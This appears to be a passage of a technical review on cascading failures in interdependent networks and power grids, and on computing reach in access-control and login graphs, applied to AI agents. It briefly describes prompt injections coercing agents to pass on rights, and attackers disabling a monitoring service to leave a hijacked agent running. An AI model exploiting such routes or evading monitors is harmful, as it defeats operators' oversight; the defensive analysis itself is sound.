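In a single network, hubs help keep the rest connected when nodes fail at random. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that interdependent networks with the same mean degree collapse more easily when their degrees are more uneven. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and because the mean degree is fixed, more links for hubs leave fewer for other nodes.

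### Whether agents' dependence is mutual

An agent ecosystem's dependence on its model provider mostly goes one way. A company's agents stop when the provider's service stops, but the provider doesn't need those agents to run its service, so their failure doesn't cause a second round of failures. The outage is a common-cause failure, however many agents it affects. The same usually holds for an identity provider. The dependence would be circular if the identity provider's engineers relied on an agent to restore the service and that agent had to log in through the same service.

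Such loops may become more common where agents maintain the systems they run on. Suppose every agent in a company relies on one server, and some of the servers rely on an agent to restart them or renew their certificates. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) analyzes the case where only part of one network relies on the other. If the agents and servers form random networks with the same, sufficiently high mean degree, the collapse is abrupt only if more than about 21% of the servers rely on agents. Below that share, failures still spread back and forth between agents and servers, but the surviving part shrinks continuously as the initial damage increases.

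The jump also weakens if the two networks depend less on each other. Son and colleagues give an equation for two random networks in which the same share of nodes in each depends on the other. They vary the number of links instead of destroying nodes. Solving the equation gives the following thresholds.

| Share of nodes that rely on the other network | Mean degree at the threshold | Share working just above the threshold |
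|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.46 | 51% |
| 75% | 2.18 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.82 | 25% |
| 33% | 1.50 | close to 0% |
| 0% | 1.00 | close to 0% |

Random networks don't jump when the level of dependence is one third or below, but this limit doesn't hold for all networks. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) finds that two square grids, where nodes link only to those next to them, collapse abruptly at any level of dependence above zero. Son and colleagues had described the change in spatial networks as generally not abrupt, so whether it is abrupt probably depends on whether the dependencies between the grids are also local. Permission graphs have no geography, but a company whose teams connect only to neighbouring teams might resemble a grid more than a random network.

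A jump can occur even if no two nodes rely directly on each other. In *Percolation of networks with directed dependency links*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2016) found jumps in networks with one-way dependencies. Whether a jump occurs in these networks depends on the share of nodes that rely on no more than one other node. One-way dependencies can form long loops if they are scattered through a network, but not if they all point at one provider. Finding out whether a company is at risk would therefore require tracing its dependencies to see whether they form loops, not just listing its most important suppliers.

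The model's other condition, that a node must belong to the giant component to function, fits agents worse. An agent that has lost contact with the rest of the company can still manage one person's calendar. Without the condition, each destroyed node would bring down only its partner, and the cascade would end there. The condition is more plausible for agents that share a single job and cannot continue without one another. How well it fits power grids, for which the model was made, is a separate empirical question.

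Backup suppliers let a system withstand more damage, but it still collapses in a jump. In *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010), each node in two networks, A and B, can work as long as at least one of its suppliers in the other network does. With a mean degree of four in both networks and an average of four suppliers per node, the collapse comes when 57% of A initially fails, compared with 39% under one-to-one dependence. As the number of suppliers grows, this threshold approaches 75%, the value for a single network, but the jump remains for any finite number. In the four-supplier example, 20% of A and 46% of B are working just before the collapse.

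In Shao and colleagues' simulations near the threshold, networks of a million nodes each either kept a large working part or lost everything, even when runs had the same settings. The range in which either outcome can occur is wider in smaller networks, since Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that its width shrinks only with the square root of the number of nodes.

An agent that can switch to a second model provider has a backup of this kind. The benefit depends on the two providers failing separately. The second may fail along with the first if both rent computers from the same cloud company, or if all of the first provider's other customers switch to the second at once.

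### Feedback from the size of the whole network

The size of the connected part can also feed back on the links themselves. Jang, Bianconi and Min (2026), in *Feedback percolation on complex networks*, treat this in general form. They start with a random graph in which each link is active with probability p, measure the giant component's share S, and raise the probability according to S. They then measure again and repeat until nothing changes. One of their cases, with a mean degree of four, uses

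probability that a link is active = p + (1 − p)S⁵

The giant component first appears at p = 0.25, the same as without feedback, because S is zero at that point and there is nothing to feed back. It then grows smoothly to 58% of the nodes before jumping to 97% at p = 0.33. A company that had passed the ordinary threshold and seen only gradual growth might conclude that the danger was over before the jump had happened. The jump disappears if feedback is much weaker and moves to the ordinary threshold if feedback is much stronger.

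Something like this could happen if people approve connectors more readily once an agent works with most of the company's systems, or click "Always allow" because their colleagues have. Feedback can also work the other way. If administrators switch off connectors when a large part of the network is affected and restore them when it isn't, the model's giant component may swing between two sizes without settling. The model's weak point is its feedback function. Jang and colleagues use a mathematically simple one that applies equally to every link, and a different function could move the jump or remove it. To forecast a jump, a company would have to estimate its own function from behaviour before the jump.

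### Agents that wait for agreement

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), a node switches once at least a given fraction of its neighbours have switched. If that fraction is one fifth, a single switched neighbour is enough to switch a node with five links or fewer. Watts calls such nodes vulnerable. One initial switch can spread through a large network only if the vulnerable nodes form a giant component of their own.

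As a result, the number of links has two thresholds. With a required fraction of one fifth, large cascades are possible in a random graph with a mean degree between 1.02 and about 5.8. Below this range, the network is too fragmented. Above it, most nodes have too many neighbours for one of them to make up a fifth. The size of a large cascade grows gradually from zero as the mean degree rises past the lower threshold. Just below the upper threshold, most initial switches die out at once, but a rare one spreads to almost the whole network. Watts notes that these cascades are harder to anticipate, because the network withstands many small shocks that look no different from the one that triggers a cascade. Well-connected nodes are much more likely than others to start a cascade near the lower threshold, but not near the upper one.

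This model would fit an agent that accepts a supplier's new bank details only if enough of its sources agree. More connectors can protect such agents, and removing some from a densely connected company could make a large cascade possible where none was before. The assumption fails for prompt injection, because a hidden instruction needs to work only once and harmless documents don't cancel it. An agent with more sources is therefore more exposed. Before applying this model, a company would have to know whether its agents weigh their sources against each other or act on what they read last.

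### Overload, rate limits and retries

Failures can also spread between nodes that don't rely on each other, because other nodes take over a failed node's work. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled networks that carry traffic between every pair of nodes by the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that run through it, and its capacity is its initial load plus a fixed margin. When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes. Any node this overloads also fails, and the traffic moves again.

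In networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few large hubs and a margin of 20%, removing the single most heavily loaded node affected more than 60% of the others. Even with a margin of 100%, the largest component shrank by more than 20%. Removing a node at random rarely did much harm, because most nodes carry little traffic. Networks in which every node had exactly three links had no cascades even at a margin of 5%. Cascades therefore depend on how unevenly the load is spread, and the number of links may be a poor guide to that.

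The counterpart in agent systems is a shared rate limit, a cap on how many requests a service will answer in a given time. If one model provider fails and its customers' agents switch to a second, the extra requests may exceed the second provider's limit. Motter and Lai's model differs from this case in three ways. Traffic in the model follows shortest paths through other nodes, whereas an agent's requests go to a particular service. An overloaded node in the model fails permanently, but a rate-limited service answers again a moment later. Total traffic in the model never rises, while agents that get no answer often try again, which adds requests.

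Retries alone can make a small excess of demand look like a collapse. Suppose agents try each request up to four times, every attempt has the same chance of being refused, and the service keeps answering as many requests as its limit allows. If demand is 1% above the limit, about 1% of requests must fail all four times, so the chance that a single attempt fails is the fourth root of 1%, or about 32%. Counting the repeats, traffic is 46% above the limit. This change is very steep but continuous, and the refusals disappear as demand falls back to the limit. A true jump would need further feedback, for example if handling refused requests slowed the service so that it answered fewer of the others.

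Agents can also wait longer after each refusal. Jang and colleagues give a similar method, congestion control in communication networks, as an example of negative feedback, which makes traffic alternate between high and low instead of failing altogether. Two companies with identical permission graphs could therefore respond very differently to the same outage if their agents use different retry settings, which the graphs don't include.

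### Choosing links to keep clusters small

A security team that reviews requests for new connectors might try to delay the giant component by approving those that join the smallest clusters. Mathematicians have studied a version of this policy in which two possible links are drawn at random at each step and a rule selects one to add. The "product rule" multiplies the sizes of the two clusters that each link would join and selects the link with the smaller product.

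The policy delays the threshold, but the growth that follows is far more sudden. Riordan and Warnke (2011) recount in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* that Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer presented simulations of the product rule in 2009 and conjectured that it caused a true jump, which became known as explosive percolation. In a network of n nodes, the largest cluster seemed to grow from at most √n nodes to at least half the network within 2n^(2/3) added links. For a million nodes, that is growth from 1,000 to 500,000 nodes within 20,000 links. In Spencer's run with random links, adding ten times as many links produced a smaller cluster.

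Riordan and Warnke proved that neither the product rule nor any other rule that chooses among a fixed number of random candidates produces a jump. A jump would need many middle-sized clusters that have not yet merged. Once such clusters hold a fixed share of the nodes, however, both proposed links will fairly often fall between them, and the rule has to merge two of them whichever link it picks. The larger the clusters are, the fewer such mergers it takes to produce a giant component, so it forms too early for these clusters to cause a jump. In *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes*, however, Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011) proved a jump for a different kind of process, in which one end of each new link can be any node and the other must come from a restricted set.

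The correction would matter less to the security team than to mathematicians, because the proof concerns the limit as networks become infinitely large. In a company with a few thousand systems, growth under the product rule would be hard to tell from a jump. Unlike the rule, however, the team can refuse both requests. Its requests also don't come at random. Employees ask for the connectors their work needs, and the most useful ones may well be those that join two large clusters.

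## Tests of cascade models on power grids and other infrastructure

Researchers have tested cascade models on power grids for longer than on most other engineered networks. They cannot cause a large blackout as an experiment, so most tests compare a simple model with a more detailed simulation, and only a few use records of real failures.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

On 28 September 2003, a blackout hit all of Italy. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), this event motivated the model of two networks that rely on each other. *Spatial Networks* (2010) describes how power station shutdowns caused Internet nodes to fail, which brought down more power stations. Buldyrev and colleagues likewise attribute the blackout to the coupling between the two networks.

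The last step of that sequence is doubtful. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, cite a report that communication failures hampered efforts to restore power. Those failures made the blackout last longer, whereas the model implies that they made it spread further. Grid operators generally control substations through their own networks, separate from the public Internet, and most of the equipment on those networks has battery backup. A substation that loses its link to the control room keeps running, although the operators can no longer monitor or control it.

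The account of a cascade between the two networks has nevertheless persisted. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013) uses Italy as its real-world example of a small failure that grew by passing back and forth between them.

Dependencies that slow repairs need a different model from dependencies that spread failures. Suppose a company's staff rely on an agent to diagnose faults, and the agent goes down along with the file store. The outage lasts longer because staff have to diagnose the fault without the agent, but no other system fails as a result. A percolation model has no repair times, so it would either leave out this dependence or represent it as a route for further failures.

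### Wiring and the flow of electricity

When a power line fails, its electricity shifts to all parallel paths, so the next line to overload may be far away. Korkali and colleagues note that many consecutive failures in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. Many network models instead assume that a failed node's load moves to its neighbours.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared measures based on wiring with a simulation of power flow. They used 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and removed up to ten nodes in five ways. Some removals were random, and others started with the nodes that had the most links or carried the most power. After each removal they calculated the connectivity loss, the average share of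 generators that a node can no longer reach. They then simulated the flow of electricity, disconnecting overloaded lines until none remained, and measured how much demand went unserved.

Averaged over many simulations, connectivity loss and blackout size showed similar trends. Across individual cases, their correlation was only 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for about 23% of the variation in blackout size. The correlation ranged from 0.138 to 0.621 depending on how the removed nodes were chosen. Many removals that reduced connectivity by less than 10% still caused very large blackouts.

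The worst attack also depended on the measure. Removing the nodes with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss. In the power-flow simulation, removing the nodes that carried the most power caused the largest blackouts, averaging 72% after ten removals, compared with 20% for random removals. A security team that ranked its systems by number of connectors could similarly misjudge which attack would be worst if its busiest systems had few connectors.

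The same wiring can also be safe on one day and fragile on another. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) reports simulations of the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. The simulations used 46 snapshots of the grid from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand. Each simulation removed three lines and tracked which others overheated as the power took new routes.

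Across all these conditions, only 10.8% of the lines ever failed from a cause such as overheating, rather than losing power because other lines had failed. A fifth of these lines, about 2% of the network, accounted for some 85% of such failures. Far fewer lines were vulnerable at any one time, with an average of 48 out of 7,637 in Texas. The average cascade size varied between conditions by a factor of ten to a hundred.

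Wiring did help explain which lines were at risk. Lines on dead-end branches almost never overheated, because power doesn't reroute through them, while 7–19% of lines closer to the network's core did. Large cascades also tended to start near the vulnerable lines. Yang and colleagues compare this with Watts's threshold model, in which large cascades start next to the nodes that switch most easily.

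The researchers compared the distribution of simulated cascade sizes with outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs transmission lines in the northwestern United States, and the largest blackouts with disturbance records for North America. Their model is therefore better supported than one tested only against another simulation, though matching the distribution of sizes is easier than forecasting a particular blackout.

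One proposal for power grids is to upgrade the lines that have failed from overload before, though this could make other lines vulnerable. For a company that uses agents, the equivalent would be to start with the connectors that have already passed on faults. The company would need records that distinguish these connectors from ones that merely stopped working because something else had failed.

### Connections that contain failures

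A link between two networks can also relieve load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht studied this with a sandpile model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011). Units of load land on random nodes, and a node that reaches its capacity passes one unit to each neighbour, which may then reach its own capacity and do the same.

In one study, researchers simulated two random networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. Raising this share from almost zero to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network by about 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Above 7.5%, the chance rose again because the extra links let load return more easily and increased the total load that the networks held. The largest cascades across both networks grew as links were added, so the owner of one network could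 lower its own risk while raising the risk to the whole system.

Brummitt and colleagues found similar effects when they ran their sandpile model on the wiring of two real grids in the southeastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and are joined by eight links. They compared this arrangement with versions that had no links and 16 links between the grids. The model's loads don't follow the laws of electricity, so the study doesn't test how real grids fail, even though it uses real wiring.

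The sandpile model also has no threshold crossing to forecast, because load builds up until the network settles at its threshold. When a unit of load arrives, a node with k links has a 1/k chance of toppling, and if it topples, it passes on k units, so the branching ratio is one. Most cascades are then small and a few are very large. If agents' work queues built up in the same way, a company would measure the same branching ratio before a small failure as before a large one.

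Korkali and colleagues tested the interdependent-network model directly, including the physics of electricity, on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. For the communication network, they copied the grid and rewired 10% of the links, because control networks tend to follow the lines they control. They then coupled some or all of the nodes across the two networks and made 5% of the nodes fail at random. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 such failures and counted how often at least half of the system survived.

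The table compares the percolation model with the three more detailed models, in which a control centre gathers measurements every minute and reduces supply and demand where this relieves overloaded lines.

| Model | How failures cross between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Fragmentation of one network breaks links in the other | Less robust |
| Vulnerable | Losing the communication node shuts down supply and demand at the power node | Less robust |
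| Intermediate | A power node that loses half its demand has a 50% chance of disabling its communication node | More robust |
| Ideal | Communication nodes never fail | More robust |

The result therefore depended on what happens to a power node when it loses its control link. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, reaches the same conclusion from other work. Coupling makes a grid stronger if a power station keeps running when its control unit fails, and weaker if the station stops. Engineers try to keep the station running, but the percolation model assumes that it stops.

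Two assumptions in the more detailed models favour coupling, namely that the control centre always chooses the best available response and that failures are random. An attacker who took over the control centre could use the same links to cause damage, and Korkali and colleagues acknowledge that automation lets cyberattacks reach more components. Hines worked on both this study and the earlier comparison of wiring with power flow, so the two aren't fully independent.

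### Networks that share links

Buldyrev and colleagues assumed that the two networks are wired independently, but real pairs of networks often share links. In *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, Radicchi (2015) derived equations for such pairs and found that the collapse becomes gradual if the shared links do enough to hold the networks together.

Radicchi applied the equations to pairs of networks that connect the same human proteins, or the same roundworm neurons, through different kinds of links. The change was smooth in these biological networks, even though shared links made up less than 10% of the total in five of the six pairs. Radicchi also paired the domestic route networks of US airlines from January 2014, counting an airport as working only if it belonged to the largest cluster of both networks. These pairs collapsed in a jump, but the jump was smaller than it would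 be in random networks because the major airports were linked to each other in both networks.

These calculations apply the percolation model to the structure of real networks, but they don't test its failure rule. The rule doesn't hold for airports, which don't close just because one airline's network has broken up. The results show that a jump calculated for random networks may be too large for real ones. Agents that exchange messages probably tend to run on servers that also exchange traffic. The two networks would then have many links in common, which would make an abrupt collapse less likely.

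### A jump in the laboratory

Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, built a physical system that jumps as the theory predicts. It consists of two stacked 31-by-31 grids of superconducting strips, separated by a thin film that conducts heat but not electricity. A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough.

The experimenters measured each superconducting grid's resistance while changing the temperature, at around three degrees above absolute zero. When current flowed through one grid at a time, its resistance changed smoothly and followed the same curve during heating and cooling. When a large enough current flowed through both, the two grids switched abruptly and together between the superconducting and normal states. They became superconducting again at a lower temperature than the one at which they had lost superconductivity.

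The feedback works as follows.

1. A strip in one grid loses its superconductivity and gives off heat.
2. The heat weakens the strip directly above or below it, which may then fail too.
3. The current in that second grid takes other routes and overloads other strips.
4. Those strips heat their counterparts in the first grid, and the cycle continues.

In a matching simulation just above the critical temperature, the resistance stayed almost constant for a long time before the grids collapsed. The same plateau occurs in the theoretical cascade where 40% of one network fails at the start.

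The experiment suits the theory unusually well. A grid has zero resistance only if an unbroken superconducting path crosses it, so the rule that only a large connected cluster works holds literally. Each strip has one counterpart, and the two affect each other equally. There are no backups or operators, and the experimenters could strengthen the dependence by raising the current. At low currents the transitions stayed smooth, as the theory predicts for weak dependence. The network theory explained why there was a jump, but the temperature of the jump could not be calculated from the wiring alone. To reproduce the measured curves, Bonamassa and colleagues had to simulate the currents and heat in each strip, using values taken from the experiment.

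In a later simulation, Yadid, Gross and colleagues found that long-range heating can make the superconductors more stable, because heat that spreads further is weaker wherever it arrives (*The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, 2026). The usual theory assumes that dependence between distant nodes is as strong as dependence between close ones, and it predicts that long-range dependence makes a network more fragile. In agent systems, extra requests behave somewhat like heat, since sharing them among more services leaves fewer for each. But a failed login service affects each of a thousand agents as badly as it would affect one.

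### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, describe the cascade using an investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. In the half hour before the blackout, two large oscillations ran through the European grid. To damp them, operators in Spain reduced exports to France and brought more lines into service, 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). These measures damped the oscillations but also raised a voltage that was already too high.

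Some power plants help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Relays disconnect a plant when the voltage exceeds a limit. The plant then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises and may trip the relays of other plants. The first large disconnection came near Granada shortly after 12:32:57, and more followed about 19 seconds later near Badajoz and elsewhere. According to the investigation, manual voltage control was too slow to respond in the final 38 seconds.

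This is a self-reinforcing cascade, but it doesn't follow the rule of any model described so far. Each plant failed because of a voltage that the others had helped to control, and no plant depended on a particular partner. The detailed simulations of Hines and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Korkali and colleagues would probably have failed to reproduce it too, because they track overloaded lines. In a model based only on wiring, the 11 extra lines would have appeared as an improvement.

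Albustami and Taha propose a method for calculating whether an event would push the voltage at any plant's relay over its limit before the controls can respond. In simulations of four standard test systems and a grid of 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the relays' response time. They developed the method after the blackout, so these results don't count as a forecast of it. The method also needs the relays' settings and delays, and the investigation found that some voltage measurements were missing.

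The blackout spread from the grid to the Internet. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, report that data centres switched to backup power and kept running, but traffic at four major Internet exchange points, where networks exchange traffic, fell by 33–70%. The disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola. Albustami and Taha list poor visibility of small power plants among the technical causes, but no communication network failure. As in Italy, there is little sign that failures passing back and forth between the two networks spread the blackout.

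Backup power determines whether a failure spreads from the grid to the Internet. The industry standard requires data centres to store enough fuel for 12 hours. In the Iberian blackout, power took 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Shreedhar and colleagues list eight grid failures with official investigations, and in four of them (Italy, Texas, Ukraine and Iberia) some customers had no power for more than 12 hours. These cases show that the duration of an outage can matter as much as the route the failure takes, but eight well-known cases aren't enough to estimate how often failures spread between infrastructures.

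They also simulated how failures would spread from the European grid to Internet exchanges, using a map of 20,085 substations and 552 buildings that host exchanges. Disabling the 5% of substations most central to the grid directly cut power to only 0.1% of exchange sites. Once the grid had split into separate islands, the share without power rose to between 8.8% and 51.7%. The range is wide because an island keeps its power only if its generation and demand balance. The simulation used two rules for this, one based on a European grid split in 2006 and the other on the Italian and Iberian collapses. The map contained more than 96% of the substations in official registries for the Netherlands and France, so the nearly sixfold uncertainty about the damage remained even with an almost complete map.

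The map was more useful for deciding what to protect. If an attacker disabled ten substations, protecting the ten that Shreedhar and colleagues' method selected reduced the number of exchange sites offline from 167 to 47, while the best standard ranking left 80 offline. The best choice also changed with the type of threat, so a company ranking its own systems this way would first need to decide whether it was guarding against outages or attacks.

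### What carries over to agents

Wiring predicts blackouts poorly mainly because of the physics of power flow, which doesn't apply to text. An agent that copies a document into five systems puts the whole document in each, and removing one connector doesn't push its content through another. The permission graph should therefore predict how far malicious instructions can spread better than a wiring diagram predicts the size of a blackout. It would predict overload less well, because when one service refuses requests, agents may send them to another that they rarely use.

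Crossing probabilities in a permission graph also depend on current conditions, since a new model version or approval setting can change them just as demand changes a power line's risk of overheating.

Backups help agents survive outages, much as batteries help data centres. An agent with a saved copy of the price list can keep writing quotations while the file store is down. But if the copy contains an error, the agent will keep repeating it after somebody has corrected the original.

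Agents also have a counterpart to the grid's control room: services that monitor them and can revoke their permissions. Grid engineers want a substation to keep running when it loses contact with the control room, and the simulations of the Polish grid support this design. The choice is harder for an agent. If it keeps working without its monitor, an outage of the monitoring service does little damage, but an attacker can disable the monitor and leave a hijacked agent running. If it stops, that attack no longer works, but one fault in the monitoring service can stop every agent.

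## Computing reach directly in login and access-control networks

The owner of a permission graph can often follow its arrows to find what is reachable, without estimating a threshold. Computer scientists have studied this calculation since the 1970s, first for users who share files and later for logins across whole organisations.

### The safety question

Computing reach is easy while permissions stay fixed, because a standard graph search crosses each link at most once. It becomes harder when users can change the permissions, since one change may make others possible. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can tell in advance if someone could ever gain a right they don't have now. This is known as the safety question.

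Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. Each cell lists rights, such as reading or owning. Commands change the table after checking that certain rights are present. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another user the right to read it. Commands can also create new users and files.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every such system. Their proof simulates a computer using permissions. Each user stands for one cell of the computer's memory, and a right that the user holds over itself records what the cell contains. Each user owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The commands carry out the computer's steps and create a new user whenever the computer needs more memory. One right leaks only if the computer eventually reaches its final state, and no general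 method can predict whether an arbitrary program will do so.

The question may still be answerable for a particular company or a restricted set of commands. For example, if the commands cannot create anything, an algorithm exists, though it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither is in the proof that the general question has no algorithm.

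How hard it is to compute an AI agent's reach depends on what the agent can change. If it only reads and writes through fixed connectors, the graph stays the same and searching it is enough. If it can create accounts, issue credentials or start other agents, the search also has to cover the graphs those changes could produce.

### Taking and granting rights

The take-grant model makes the safety question easy by allowing only four kinds of change. Its graph contains active nodes, such as users, and passive ones, such as files. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) analyses a version in which an active node can do the following:

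- **Take:** copy any right held by a node over which it has the take right.
- **Grant:** give any right it holds to a node over which it has the grant right.
- **Create:** add a new node and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** delete its own rights over another node.

Suppose a sales agent has the grant right over a records agent, which lets it give rights to the records agent, and the records agent can read the customer database. Four steps, adapted from an example of Snyder's, let the sales agent read the database too, even though it seems unable to get rights back from the records agent.

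1. The sales agent creates a folder, over which it holds the take and grant rights.
2. It grants the records agent the grant right over the folder.
3. The records agent grants the folder the right to read the database. In practice, this could mean saving a password there.
4. The sales agent takes that right from the folder.

Among active nodes that all cooperate, a right can travel in either direction along any unbroken chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point. Chains that run through passive nodes work only if their arrows form certain patterns. *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) and *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) give tests whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

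Step 3 works only if the records agent cooperates. Assuming that everyone cooperates may be too pessimistic for a company's employees, but a prompt injection could make an agent cooperate without its owner intending it. Snyder also worked out when a right can be stolen, which means obtained without any original holder granting it to anyone. The thief must be able to get the take right over one of the original holders. The sales agent cannot do this, so it can obtain access only with the records agent's help. Snyder's method for finding the smallest number of nodes that must act gives two here. A company could use the same method to find how many agents an attacker would have to control or deceive.

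Information can also spread without any change in permissions. In an example from *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979), a user called Charlie copies a private file into a shared mailbox, where Baker reads it. Baker learns what the file contains without having the right to open it. A linear-time search can find such routes too. Each step needs an active node to do the reading or writing, so two files in a row with no user between them block the transfer. An agent with access to both files could remove that barrier.

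### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the steps an intruder could take. Each step becomes available once all its preconditions hold. For example, a step may require both having a password and being able to connect to a server. Reach is calculated like the closure of a capability hypergraph, by adding steps until no more become available. If every step has only one precondition, this only requires following the graph's arrows.

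Deciding which arrows to draw can be difficult. SpecterOps' *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025) describes a security assessment of a company that used a tool to find passwords and other secrets left in program code. The tool's alerts contained credentials for many otherwise separate systems. The assessors needed only one type of secret to reach their objective, but other types could have appeared in the alerts on another day. SpecterOps gives an example in which an assessor sees 100 of 1,000 possible types. Drawing arrows only for the type the assessors used would understate reach, while drawing them for all 1,000 would include many routes that don't exist. An agent that can search a company's shared files raises the same problem, because its reach depends on which passwords people have left in those files.

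### Limiting stored logins at Los Alamos

Computers often store the credentials of people who log in to them. An attacker who controls one computer can steal these credentials, use them to log in to another computer and find more there. Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues studied this risk in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (2014), using nine months of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The records covered 708 million logins by 11,362 users on 22,284 computers. For their experiments, they chose two ten-hour working days, each with more than 8,000 users and about 10,000 computers, and linked each user to the computers the user had logged in to.

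They then replayed the logins with a limit on how many users' credentials each computer could store, trying every limit from 1 to 25. When a computer was full, new credentials replaced the oldest. The largest cluster shrank as the limit fell, with no sudden change. Shrinking it to less than a tenth of its unrestricted size required a limit of two, which they considered impractical. The clusters stayed large because some users logged in to many computers and so connected them.

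In a second experiment, the same limit also applied to the number of computers a user could be logged in to at once. This time there was a threshold at around four. On the first day, raising the limit from three to five increased the largest cluster from 26 computers to 1,476, or 15% of the total.

Hagberg and colleagues compared this with a random network in which each of n computers stores the credentials of d users, picked from m users in total. A giant component appears when

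d(d − 1)n / m > 1

The same condition applies to the earlier example of 50 agents and 1,000 systems, with agents in place of computers and systems in place of users. With 1,000 computers and 10,000 users, the threshold is 3.7, close to the one in the experiment.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hagberg and colleagues set n to 1,000, which left out the roughly 9,000 of 10,000 computers that had only one user. With all 10,000 in the formula, the threshold would have been below two. The network also resembled the model only under the second limit, which they doubted a real login system could enforce. They assumed that people would keep working in the same way, and they measured clusters rather than attacks.

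The researchers also removed all logins to the central servers that check users' identities, because every user contacts them continuously. A company mapping its agents would face a similar decision about services that every agent uses. Including such a service may connect the whole graph into one cluster, but leaving it out may hide a real route.

### Choosing which links to cut

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) used a directed graph to study the same kind of attack in a much larger organisation. An arrow runs from a machine to each account logged in on it, because whoever controls the machine can act as that account. Other arrows run from accounts to the security groups they belong to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administer. The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007, and the graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 4.5 million arrows.

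An attacker had a path to more than 1,000 other machines from 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen starting machines. This figure doesn't account for the order of logins. In a separate test, Dunagan and colleagues did account for it and assumed that credentials disappeared immediately after each login. The median attacker could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

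The Heat-ray program searches for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It scores each arrow by how many shortest paths between nodes cross it. An administrator accepts or rejects the proposed changes, and the program uses these decisions to estimate which other changes would be acceptable. In the first round, the accepted changes removed administrative rights from nine overly large groups and changed how 69 automated scripts logged in. These changes alone reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453.

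After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, 41 were left. Reviewing the proposals and running the program took less than three hours in total. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that anyone could get the number down to zero, because important administrators have to log in somewhere.

They also tried simpler ways of choosing what to change. One ranked groups by the number of accounts in the group times the number of machines it administered. Another ranked accounts by the number of machines they logged in to times the number they administered, then restricted each account to one login machine.

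| Changes made | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that can reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Accounts chosen by the simple ranking | over 776 |
| Groups chosen by the simple ranking | over 503 |
| Both simple rankings | over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The simple rankings multiply incoming links by outgoing ones, like the percolation condition for directed networks. They find nodes that a lot could pass through, but they don't measure whether those nodes connect otherwise separate parts of the network. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) supports this explanation. It simulates an attacker who steals credentials from one machine after another, and finds that the machines that help the attacker most are often unremarkable individually, but their connections to each other give the attacker wide access.

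Heat-ray's results come from recalculating the graph, not from observing attacks after an organisation made the changes. They also come from only one organisation. It started far above any threshold, but knowing that would not have helped its administrators choose which links to remove.

### Influence between AI agents

Parisel draws arrows between AI agents based on the idea of the shared mailbox. Parisel calls a shared resource or a direct message channel between two agents a "meeting", and treats message channels as two-way because a reply can also carry a prompt injection.

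Each meeting gets a score for how widely the two agents' permissions are spread across the company. The score compares everything the first agent can write to with everything the second can read, and uses the pair of resources that are furthest apart:

score = F × 2^(−(2D + 1))

D is the level in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at level zero. F ranges from one to two and is higher for more sensitive resources. Two resources that have only the company in common therefore score four times as much as two equally sensitive ones in the same top-level division. The influence graph includes only arrows with a score of at least θ, the security team's policy threshold.

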